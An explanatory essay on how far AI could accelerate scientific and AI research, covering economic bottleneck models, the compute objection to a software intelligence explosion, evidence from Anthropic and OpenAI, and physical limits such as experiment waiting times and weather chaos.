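Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2019 paper on AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, has built a model of how much such bottlenecks matter. It applies the CES formula to research tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and asks how much progress a fixed budget can buy. Suppose that some tasks stay as expensive as they are now and account for a share r of spending, while all the others become free. Progress then speeds up by the factor

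$$r^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

This gives a larger gain than the formula Jones and Tonetti use for GDP, because the laboratory can move the money it saves to the remaining tasks. With r at two thirds and σ at 0.5, research becomes 2.25 times as fast. If the laboratory moved no money, research would become only 1.5 times as fast.

About two thirds of research spending in the United States goes to people, and the rest goes to equipment, buildings and materials. The table assumes that every task that machines do becomes free, including tasks AI takes over from people.

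| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if σ = 0.5 | Speed-up if σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | 9 | 27 |
| 90% | 225 | 3,375 |

At σ = 0.5, AI cannot produce a tenfold speed-up, however intelligent it is, until it takes over slightly more than half of the human tasks. After that, taking over more tasks usually helps much more than doing the same tasks better.

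The large figures in the last row depend on machines of all kinds becoming free, but AI will not make a telescope or a centrifuge infinitely productive just by thinking. If half of the spending on machines and materials stays as it is, the 225 falls to about 18. Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI perfects half of the machine tasks but takes over no human tasks, research speeds up by just 44%.

The value of 0.5 comes from work by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who studied hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found roughly this value for the median field. But they observed how output changed with the people on a team, so the value may not apply to machines. Benjamin Jones also points to the slow progress of economics despite cheap computing, much as Charles Jones points to the desktop computer. The two arguments are equally hard to apply to AI that can make decisions.

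Like the growth models, this model has a fixed list of tasks. It can still represent a simulation replacing an experiment, by moving a task from people and instruments to AI. If such replacements halve r, research becomes four times as fast at σ = 0.5. All these figures describe the initial speed-up, which fades if discoveries get harder as a field advances, as they have in many fields.

### The 15-fold scenario

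Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (November 2026), a study led by Benjamin Jones, Johannes Hermle and Lukas Althoff, quantifies this for particular fields. It combines 207,049 research sessions with a survey of 528 researchers and a list of 7,262 research tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the main scenarios, which hold the research budget constant.

| Scenario | Fields that are mostly computational | Laboratory sciences |
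|---|---|---|
| Scientists everywhere adopt current AI | 1.96 times in computer science, 2.02 in statistics | 1.41 times in chemistry |
| AI does all non-physical work | 15 to 16 times | 3 to 4 times |

The difference between the columns comes largely from physical work, which takes about 40% of researchers' time in biology, chemistry and materials science. If that work also made up 40% of spending and everything else were free, Benjamin Jones's formula with σ = 0.5 would give a factor of 6.25. The published range of three to four is therefore fairly cautious compared with his own model.

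These are scenarios, not forecasts, and even the doubling from current AI has been calculated but not observed. Anthropic sells the AI being studied, and AI models supplied most of the key measures, including which tasks AI can do. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, the study estimates that current AI could take over 27% to 52% of researchers' hours, depending on the field, with a median of 38%. About 40% of the surveyed researchers, who already used AI, expect it to carry out whole research projects by 2030.

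The contrast between fields is more reliable than the exact multiples. Laboratory scientists would gain a great deal from AI that did all their thinking, but to get much beyond a factor of four they would also need robots, faster measurements or simulations good enough to replace experiments. The 15-fold figure for computational fields has a different weakness, because the scenarios do not fully count equipment costs. This omission may be small in statistics, but it matters more in AI research, where experiments run on very expensive chips.

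## Whether AI research can get around limits on computing power

Better AI can do more of the research that improves AI. If this feedback loop were strong enough, progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. The main objection is that researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes research compute, the computing power a developer uses for experiments and trial training runs. If AI supplied a thousand times as many researchers but no new chips, each researcher would get a thousandth of the compute, and most would soon be waiting to run their experiments.

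### How low the speed limit might be

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, argue that if cognitive labour and research compute are complements (σ below 1), better software can speed up research only until compute becomes the bottleneck. In a 2025 Forethought paper on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson calculated how fast progress could become for different values of ρ, the exponent in the CES formula. With equal weights on labour and compute, unlimited labour makes progress about 6 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and 32 times as fast at ρ = −0.2. The table also shows the effect of smaller increases in labour.

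| ρ | σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |

These figures are limits on the speed of research, not on how capable AI can eventually become. At six times the present pace, a year would bring six years of progress, at least until new ideas became harder to find. But a speed limit usually stops each improvement from making the next one come faster.

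As with Jones's menus of techniques, we cannot tell from small increases in labour which value of ρ is right, because different values give similar speeds. With ten times the labour, every ρ from −0.4 to 0 gives a speed between 2.4 and 3.2.

### Ways to need less compute

Davidson doubts that the limit is as low as 6. He argues that economists' estimates of ρ mostly describe ordinary industries over periods too short for firms to change their methods. Substitution gets easier with time (in Jones's theory of techniques, σ eventually reaches 1), and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days.

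AI research is probably easier to reorganise than a factory, because the same chips can run almost any experiment and a company can install new software in minutes. But time alone may not be enough, since an estimate for American industries that allowed at least eight years for adjustment still put σ at only about 0.4. Researchers would also need compute for experiments to find out which compute-saving methods work.

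Davidson next replies that researchers can run small experiments and extrapolate. If a run with a thousandth of the compute is informative enough, a company can do a thousand experiments with the compute that one full-size run would use. But some improvements help much more in large runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for Mixture of Experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ calculations, but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵.

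Suppose the gain in this example grows by the same factor, about 1.3, with each tenfold increase in compute. Runs of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ calculations would then show gains of 0.66 and 0.85, so the design makes training worse at those sizes. A researcher who tried only one of these runs would reject the idea, but one who saw the gain rise from 0.66 to 0.85 to 1.1 could predict the fourfold gain, using about a 90,000th of the compute of a full-sized run. Better thinking would help here, though real trends are seldom so regular.

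How much this matters depends on where progress comes from. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may come from using a few scale-dependent changes at larger scale, and that most software progress might come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ calculations, a millionth of Davidson's 10²⁵, so small experiments can detect improvements in data. But Patel and Han measured improvements that others had already found, so their results don't show how much compute it took to find them.

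Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company with the same chips can run more experiments. This is true when the models being tested are no more capable than before. A company whose algorithms become ten times as efficient can run ten times as many experiments on models as good as last year's. But the advantage disappears if it needs to experiment on models close to its new best one, because the company will have used its more efficient algorithms and all its available compute to make that model more capable. Davidson's argument works to the extent that lessons from weaker models still apply to stronger ones.

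His last main reply is that AI can improve by several routes, and only one has to be free of the bottleneck. Recent history offers some support. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict huge amounts of text and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

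In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that the capability of AI models that anyone can download rises about half as fast as at the frontier, even when the quality of pretraining stays constant. Developers can therefore keep improving models when one method stalls. This has not freed them from limits on computing power, because reinforcement learning also needs a great deal of it. The different methods also use the same chips, so a shortage could block all of them at once.

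Davidson uses an extreme case to show that the speed limit is not absolute. With enough AI workers, each could do a little of a neural network's arithmetic by thinking, so together they could run an experiment without any research compute. But AI workers run on chips too. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion calculations to produce one token (a word or part of a word). If it needed ten tokens to work out one multiplication, it would use two trillion calculations to do what a chip can do in one. The case shows that the CES formula cannot be exactly right for unlimited labour, but it provides almost no evidence about a practical speed-up.

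In April 2025 Davidson leaned towards a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which puts the limit at 32 times the present speed or higher. He gave the compute objection a 10 to 40% chance of being right. His November 2026 post on scale-dependent algorithms slightly weakens the case for an explosion, because each new idea would need more chips to deliver its full benefit and the number of chips would not be growing.

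### What spending on compute suggests

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, offered a different argument against a low ρ. He estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the labour devoted to frontier research had grown by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Compute per researcher must then have grown at least ten-thousandfold. In the CES formula, a company that buys the cheapest mix of inputs divides its spending according to

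$$\frac{\text{spending on compute}}{\text{spending on labour}}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\rho}$$

where K is compute, L is labour and α is the weight of compute. If ρ is −0.4 and the company starts by spending equally on both, a ten-thousandfold rise in K/L reduces compute's share of spending from 50% to about 2%. At −0.2 it falls to 14%. In reality the share has risen, although each calculation has become much cheaper.

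Greenblatt also observed that the formula is symmetrical. A company whose only computer was an abacus could have used it to conclude that today's chips would make research only about six times as fast. Davidson replied that the starting point matters. Another researcher would be nearly useless at such a company, so it would make no sense to weight researchers and compute equally. Today's companies pay very high salaries for top researchers, who still ask for more compute, so both seem valuable.

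Greenblatt also imagines a company with OpenAI's resources whose staff think a tenth as fast, and whose best researcher is no better than OpenAI's median technical employee. He expects it to progress perhaps a tenth as fast as OpenAI. It would then be surprising if the benefits of faster and better thinking ran out exactly at the level of OpenAI's researchers. Davidson considers this probably the strongest argument for high substitutability.

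The example is weaker evidence against a low ρ than it first appears. At ρ = −0.4, a tenth of the labour makes research 4.1 times slower, while ten times the labour makes it 2.4 times faster. The benefits of adding labour diminish gradually rather than stopping suddenly at today's level. The formula conflicts with the example only if the slower company would be ten times slower, which is Greenblatt's intuition.

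He thinks the sceptics' view may be defensible if the formula is asymmetric, so that more compute would always speed up research, but more labour could multiply the speed only up to some maximum, perhaps ten, however much compute there was. This could happen if nobody can improve an experiment's design beyond a certain point, and if researchers then learn more from one larger experiment than from several small ones. Oddly, this implies that further labour would become worthless if labour and compute grew together for long enough. Greenblatt finds that a bit wild. Davidson does not, but he doubts the limit would matter before research was at least ten times as fast.

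The spending argument persuaded Davidson that ρ in the simple formula should be above −0.2. But he suggested that the relevant input might be the number of experiments near the size of a frontier training run. If each experiment needs 1% of the compute of that run, a company with three times the compute of the run can do 300 experiments. If the run and the company's compute both grow a thousandfold, the company can still do only 300. It has to spend far more on compute to keep research going at the same rate, so the share of spending that goes to compute can rise even if σ is low.

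### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried both ways of counting. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations of a company in a particular year. They assumed that AI did not yet contribute to research labour, and that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and research compute. In the simple version, this implies

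$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+\text{constant}$$

where H is the number of staff, w is their average pay and r is the price of compute. If companies buy much more compute per person when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, σ is high. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58. If compute halves in price relative to wages, companies then use about six times as much of it per person and spend about three times as much on it relative to pay. By this estimate, labour and compute are good substitutes.

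The other version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which depends on research compute divided by the compute used for training. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would not help without more experiments.

The answer reverses because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Frontier models grew so quickly that the amount of compute each experiment needed outweighed the fall in its price. When compute became cheaper, companies spent a larger share of their budgets on it, as they would with a good substitute for labour. But a company that spends a growing share of its budget on experiments while their price rises must find them hard to replace.

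The second estimate has a serious weakness. AI developers rarely say how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. Using one ratio fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption, so the data contain no examples of a company with more or fewer of them.

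Because research compute always equals a third of training compute, the second regression only tests whether companies with the same amount of training compute employ fewer people when wages are high relative to the price of compute. They did not, which could mean that people and experiments are complements, or that these companies were expanding as fast as they could while competition for staff pushed up pay. The headcounts include employees who don't do research, and all the data come from just four companies.

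Whitfill and Wu treat both estimates with caution. The first uses better data, but if its formula were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the result so much. They consider a software intelligence explosion plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires each improvement in algorithms to make the next so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

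Developers could publish the missing ratio. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that companies regularly report how they allocate compute. A few years of such figures would show whether the number of near-frontier experiments has stayed constant.

### The compute that AI researchers run on

AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this use of compute and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

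A software intelligence explosion requires AI efficiency and capability to both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit research, as in Benjamin Jones's model. At σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, halving the human share of tasks raises the limit on total research about sixfold. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so the AI workforce becomes more versatile but not larger.

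Tadepalli turns this into two ratios, both of which have to be above 1:

$$r_E=\frac{g_\nu}{g_R}\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C=\frac{g_\alpha}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

Here $g_R$ is the growth rate of research labour, $g_\nu$ is the growth rate of efficiency, and $g_\alpha$ is the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks. Research staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year and efficiency about 2.5-fold. The logarithmic growth rates are therefore 0.86 and 0.92, so $r_E$ is 1.07. Doubling the total research done so far would slightly more than double efficiency, which is just enough to keep the loop going.

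Tadepalli estimates the human share using results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates 60% of the remaining human work, and attributes a little under half of the growth in task length to software. These estimates give an $r_C$ of 3.45, well above 1.

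When he varied all the inputs at random within plausible ranges, both ratios were above 1 in 49% of cases. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. Uncertainty about efficiency's growth rate matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

With $r_E$ so close to 1, modest corrections can change the answer. Scale-dependent algorithms are one possible correction. In Davidson's made-up figures, a company that compares its new algorithms with its old ones at the new, larger scale finds a gain of 3.3 times. If it instead tests them at the old scale, the gain is 2.5 times. The growth rate falls by about a quarter, and the same correction applied to Tadepalli's $r_E$ would reduce it to about 0.8. Davidson is right that a quarter is modest next to the uncertainty in these estimates,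 but it is more than enough to cross the line. (Tadepalli's main source measures the cost of running models rather than of training them, so the true correction is probably smaller.)

The more important gap is that experimental compute, in Tadepalli's words, "appears nowhere in the model". If we add experiments as a task that thinking cannot replace and the available chips cannot speed up, the share of research that AI cannot do never falls to zero. The capability condition then eventually fails, however quickly AI learns the other tasks. The 49% therefore applies only if experiments do not become the bottleneck. It is a further condition for an explosion and does not answer the compute objection.

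### Faster research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides direct evidence about AI's effect on AI research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

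METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Research compute is a separate matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute as well. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

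$$\text{software progress}\propto L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$$

If compute is fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If compute grows in step with labour, doubling both is enough, and compute accounts for 45% of the increase. Allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is less than half.

By the same formula, a fourfold acceleration of labour with no extra compute would make progress 2.1 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold acceleration as AI help worth as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without AI.

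But this is a Cobb-Douglas formula, which assumes σ = 1, so it could not show a speed limit even if one existed. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is good evidence that no limit is binding yet. The finding doesn't cover what would happen if Anthropic stopped adding chips.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has since published a longer record, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), of how well its models predict text after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between for the next piece of text, so a perplexity of 2 is like guessing a coin toss. Its logarithm is the pretraining loss, and lower is better for both. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the figures because he wants AI developers to use perplexity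 in shared safety standards.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI code that the models had not seen in training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

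The accelerating fall in loss at OpenAI does not rule out a research bottleneck, because larger training runs reduce loss just as better algorithms do. We cannot tell from the loss record alone how much each contributed. Under the usual scaling laws, steady growth in compute should not make loss fall faster and faster, so either OpenAI's training runs started to grow more quickly or its algorithms started to improve more quickly, and quite possibly both.

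One explanation relies heavily on compute. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company had far more compute than its earlier pretraining runs had used. It may have fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human ideas and then scaled up several times quickly. This fits the timing well and doesn't require a large contribution from AI systems doing research. It would also mean that progress had been unusually slow before then, which exaggerates the contrast with the later period.

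Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that the figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He takes the recent improvement as further evidence that progress is accelerating. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, partly because the test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into pieces during this period, which may affect comparisons with the oldest models.

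A sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean that ability rises seven times faster. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply. He calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that two broad indices of AI capability show no similar break in trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

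The record is fairly weak evidence against the compute objection. It is evidence that no bottleneck prevented OpenAI from making rapid progress in 2026, while it was adding both chips and AI labour. The objection is about what happens when labour grows enormously and chips do not, which no frontier company has tried.

### An experiment that would measure σ

A developer could try this on a smaller scale by giving teams of AI agents the same research goal, such as reducing the compute needed to train a model to a certain loss. It would randomly assign each team a different combination of labour and research compute. Labour and compute could each be 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times a starting amount, which makes 16 combinations. The developer would have to budget separately for the chips that run the agents and the chips that run their experiments.

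The teams with more labour but the same compute would show how quickly the benefits of extra thinking diminish. Those with more compute but the same labour would show whether the formula is symmetrical or Greenblatt's asymmetric version fits better. If ten times as much of both speeds up research less than tenfold, the agents are probably duplicating one another's work. Without the teams that get more of both, researchers could mistake duplication for a shortage of compute.

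The amount of labour must vary widely, because noisy results could hide the small differences that the formula predicts for ten times the labour. With a thousand times the labour, the formula predicts a speed of 4.9 if ρ is −0.4 and 18 if ρ is −0.1. Each combination would need several teams, because research depends partly on luck.

The developer should then test each team's best method in a training run much larger than any the team could do with its own compute. Otherwise a team with little compute might appear successful because it found improvements that work only in small models. These final runs would be the expensive part. A cheaper version could use the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, but its results might not apply to frontier models.

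Running the experiment for different lengths of time would test whether the agents can redesign how they do research. If σ rose from 0.5 after a week to 0.9 after three months, the agents would have found ways of working that need fewer or smaller experiments. If it stayed at 0.5, the extra time would not have helped these agents get around the shortage of computing power, though more capable ones might find methods they had missed.

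## Physical limits: waiting times, unpredictability and missing data

A company can buy more chips when it runs short, but some limits come from nature. Cells take time to grow, small errors ruin long forecasts, and some questions need observations that nobody has made. Redesign can remove such a limit if it comes from the current technique, but not if it is part of the goal.

### Waiting times

Suppose a project takes ten years. Six of them are unavoidable waiting, because experiments have a time floor, and the other four are work that AI can speed up. If AI did that work instantly, the project would still take six years, so it would go at most 1.67 times as fast. With W years of waiting, C years of other work and AI that does this work s times as fast, the speed-up over the original ten years is

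$$\frac{10}{W+C/s}$$

Now suppose a new method cuts the waiting to one year. The limit rises to 10.

| Speed of the other work | Speed-up with 6 years of waiting | With 1 year of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 1 | 2 |
| 10 times as fast | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| Instant | 1.67 | 10 |

Sceptics and optimists can agree on all of these numbers and still disagree about whether AI would find the new method, and how soon. If developing it takes three years, the first project takes four years in total, and only later projects become ten times as fast. If researchers will trust the new method only after running the old one beside it for six years, the first project saves no time. They can avoid that delay if they have old experiments with known results to check the new method against.

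Makers of sterile medical packaging already use heat to shorten shelf-life tests. A package may have to last five years on a shelf, but a common rule of thumb is that the chemical reactions that spoil it go twice as fast for every 10°C increase. At 55°C instead of 25°C, the packaging ages eight times as fast, so the test takes seven and a half months instead of five years. Much more heat would soften the plastic and ruin it in a way that never happens on a shelf. Manufacturers also keep some packages at room temperature for the full five years to check the result, but they can usually start selling before then.

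Waiting is harder to shorten when experiments must follow one another. Suppose the six years consist of 12 experiments of six months each, and each result decides which of two versions of the next experiment to run. A laboratory with enough equipment could run every possible version of the first four experiments at once, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 experiments. Three such rounds would finish the series in 18 months with 45 experiments instead of 12. Finishing it in a single round would take 4,095 experiments. Extra equipment does not help if an experiment needs the physical product of the one before, such as the offspring of the last generation of mice, rather than just its result.

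*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kevin Kelly's essay on "thinkism", proposes running experiments faster, on a smaller scale and in parallel, and choosing them better. One of its examples is a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once. This greatly shortens a search through many compounds, though each test takes as long as before. Another example is dropping a grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of weights from a tower. A weight takes 3.2 seconds to fall 50 metres but 14 thousandths of a second to fall a millimetre. Shrinking the experiment works here because gravity follows the same law at both sizes. It works less well in medicine, because a dish of cells does not always react as a person would.

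### Why better measurements extend forecasts so little

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the standard formulas. If the error in the starting measurements is $\delta_0$ and errors grow at rate λ, the error at time t is

$$\delta(t)\approx\delta_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size the user can accept, Δ. Solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

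$$T\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

The horizon therefore grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so each tenfold improvement in precision adds the same number of days.

Forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics are now useful for about ten days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate by Zhang and colleagues that measuring the atmosphere's starting state ten times as precisely would extend this to about 15 days. If every further tenfold improvement also added five days, a 30-day forecast would need measurements 10,000 times as precise as today's, and a one-year forecast would need measurements 10⁷¹ times as precise.

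Even this may be too optimistic. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that in some fluids the horizon stays finite however small the starting error is. Turbulent air contains eddies of many sizes, and small ones change faster than large ones. In the argument that Valadão and colleagues retell, an error takes only 0.63 times as long to spread through eddies of half the size. Measuring ever smaller eddies therefore adds less and less time:

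$$1+0.63+0.63^2+\dots\approx 2.7$$

If halving the size of the smallest eddies in a forecast added 24 hours, halving it again would add 15 hours, and all possible halvings together would add no more than 65 hours. At extremely small scales, friction smooths the flow and the logarithmic formula applies again, but the precision required there is unrealistic. The random motion of molecules also creates errors that no instrument can remove in advance. If Lorenz was right, no technique can forecast the exact weather on a given day months ahead.

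### What AI weather models changed

Another supposed limit on forecasting came from the forecasting method. An old estimate held that forecasting from past data alone, without the equations of physics, would need about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models trained on about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the old estimate assumed forecasters would look for a past day almost identical to today and see what followed. Such close matches for the whole planet are extraordinarily rare. A neural network instead learns how the weather changes over the next few hours, and it can apply what it learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere.

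Hassanzadeh and colleagues also argue that the models benefit from coarse data. The records leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so a model learns their average effect on large weather systems without the errors that grow from them. The researchers tested four versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version's for only 2.0, although small errors grew more realistically in the 1-hour version. Some of that difference may arise because the 1-hour version reuses its own output 24 times as often.

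AI therefore avoided the need for an impossible amount of data, but it has not pushed useful forecasts far beyond ten days. Vonich and Hakim offer some evidence that much longer forecasts are possible. They adjusted the starting conditions in GraphCast, another AI model, until its forecasts matched the weather that actually followed in 2020. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and some skill remained for 33 days. But they had to know the outcome to make the adjustments, and nobody yet knows whether such starting conditions could be found in advance. In Pangu-Weather the same starting conditions reduced errors by at most 21%, which suggests that many of the adjustments corrected GraphCast's own faults. Very small errors also don't grow as rapidly in AI weather models as they do in the real atmosphere, so a 33-day forecast in one of these models is weak evidence against Lorenz's limit.

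### Controlling or avoiding the weather

People often don't need a long forecast if they can control the system. Nobody can predict which way a broomstick balanced on a hand will lean a minute from now, but a person can keep it upright by watching it and making small corrections. If errors grow tenfold in five days, they grow by about 58% a day. Someone who could remove 37% of the error each day would keep it from growing, without forecasting more than a day ahead.

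This has worked in simulations. *Closed-loop adaptive control of extreme events in a turbulent flow* (2019) describes a controller that acts on a chaotic flow only when it expects an extreme event. In *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025), small, well-timed nudges prevented extremes in a very simple model of the atmosphere. That model does not represent cloud seeding or any other way to deliver the nudges. Delivering them is probably the harder problem, because nobody can push on the atmosphere everywhere that errors grow.

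According to *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024), no study had yet controlled severe weather in the real world. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) describes Project Stormfury, which tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them from aircraft, and a Japanese research programme that aims to make heavy rain less intense by 2050.

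Avoiding the effects of weather is often easier than forecasting it. A grower who wants tomatoes in March can heat a greenhouse without knowing in January how cold it will be outside. A city can build for the worst storm it expects instead of forecasting when the storm will come. These are redesigns in the strict sense, because the long forecast was never part of the goal. But they take time and materials to build, so they replace a limit on prediction with the construction delays that Binder's growth estimates include.

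### When a new instrument is the redesign

Particle physics is Amodei's example of a field that lacks data. An experiment with two equally likely outcomes can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Ten ideal experiments could therefore pick one theory out of 1,024. But if the remaining theories all predict the same results at the energies a collider can reach, no analysis of its data can tell them apart. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not find it until 2012, after building a collider powerful enough to produce it in sufficient numbers.

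Redesign would mean getting the same information without a bigger collider. Physicists have sometimes done this. In the 1930s they discovered two particles, the positron and the muon, in cosmic rays from space. Today, extremely precise measurements of the electron in an ordinary laboratory can rule out some theories about particles too heavy for the largest collider to make.

Such measurements can show that current theory is missing something without identifying what. Whether a collider is necessary therefore depends on the question. Physicists may be able to choose between two theories without one, but to produce a new heavy particle and watch it decay, they need a machine or a natural source with enough energy. AI could help them choose between theories by finding the cheapest measurement for which the theories predict different results, a search that is mostly thinking.

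### How much can thinking get from existing data?

Kelly's argument against thinkism is strongest as a claim about missing information. Evolution could have produced many mechanisms of ageing, and existing data are compatible with more than one, so even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to find out which is real. The result of each experiment would determine what to test next, and a treatment that worked in cells would still need testing in people.

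Kelly also argues in *The Thinkism Fallacy* (The Technium) that solving problems takes experience, imagination and persistence as well as intelligence. This is a weaker objection to AI, because AI can be very persistent and can learn from far more recorded experience than any person could.

The information argument shows that some experiments are necessary, but not how many, or that each one must be slow. Kelly expects immortality to require "many generations of experiments on living organisms", but he gives no support for this. *Think Twice* suggests, also without support, that a more intelligent researcher might need ten experiments where others need a thousand.

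The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued some months earlier that a great deal can be learned from very little data. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), people in a world with an average IQ of 140 receive a message from another universe at one bit per second. The first picture contains about four million bits, and another arrives every ten years. By the third, people have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe, because thousands of brilliant scientists have had years to study each picture. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

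He accepts that there is a theoretical limit, the same halving of possibilities that applies to particle physics, but says it is far beyond anything humans have achieved. His standard for perfect use of evidence is Solomonoff induction, which considers every theory a computer could represent and gives simpler ones more weight. This method needs infinite computing power, so although the gap between human scientists and the theoretical limit is real, it doesn't show how much of that gap a physical AI could close.

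The computational physicist titotal objects in *could a superintelligence deduce* that the apple video contains almost none of the necessary evidence. Three frames allow one estimate of the apple's acceleration, and checking that it is constant takes a fourth. Further frames add very little. The video also would not show that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other billions of times more weakly than a gentle breeze pushes on them. In ten seconds, that pull would move each apple about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of that, but the conclusion is the same.)

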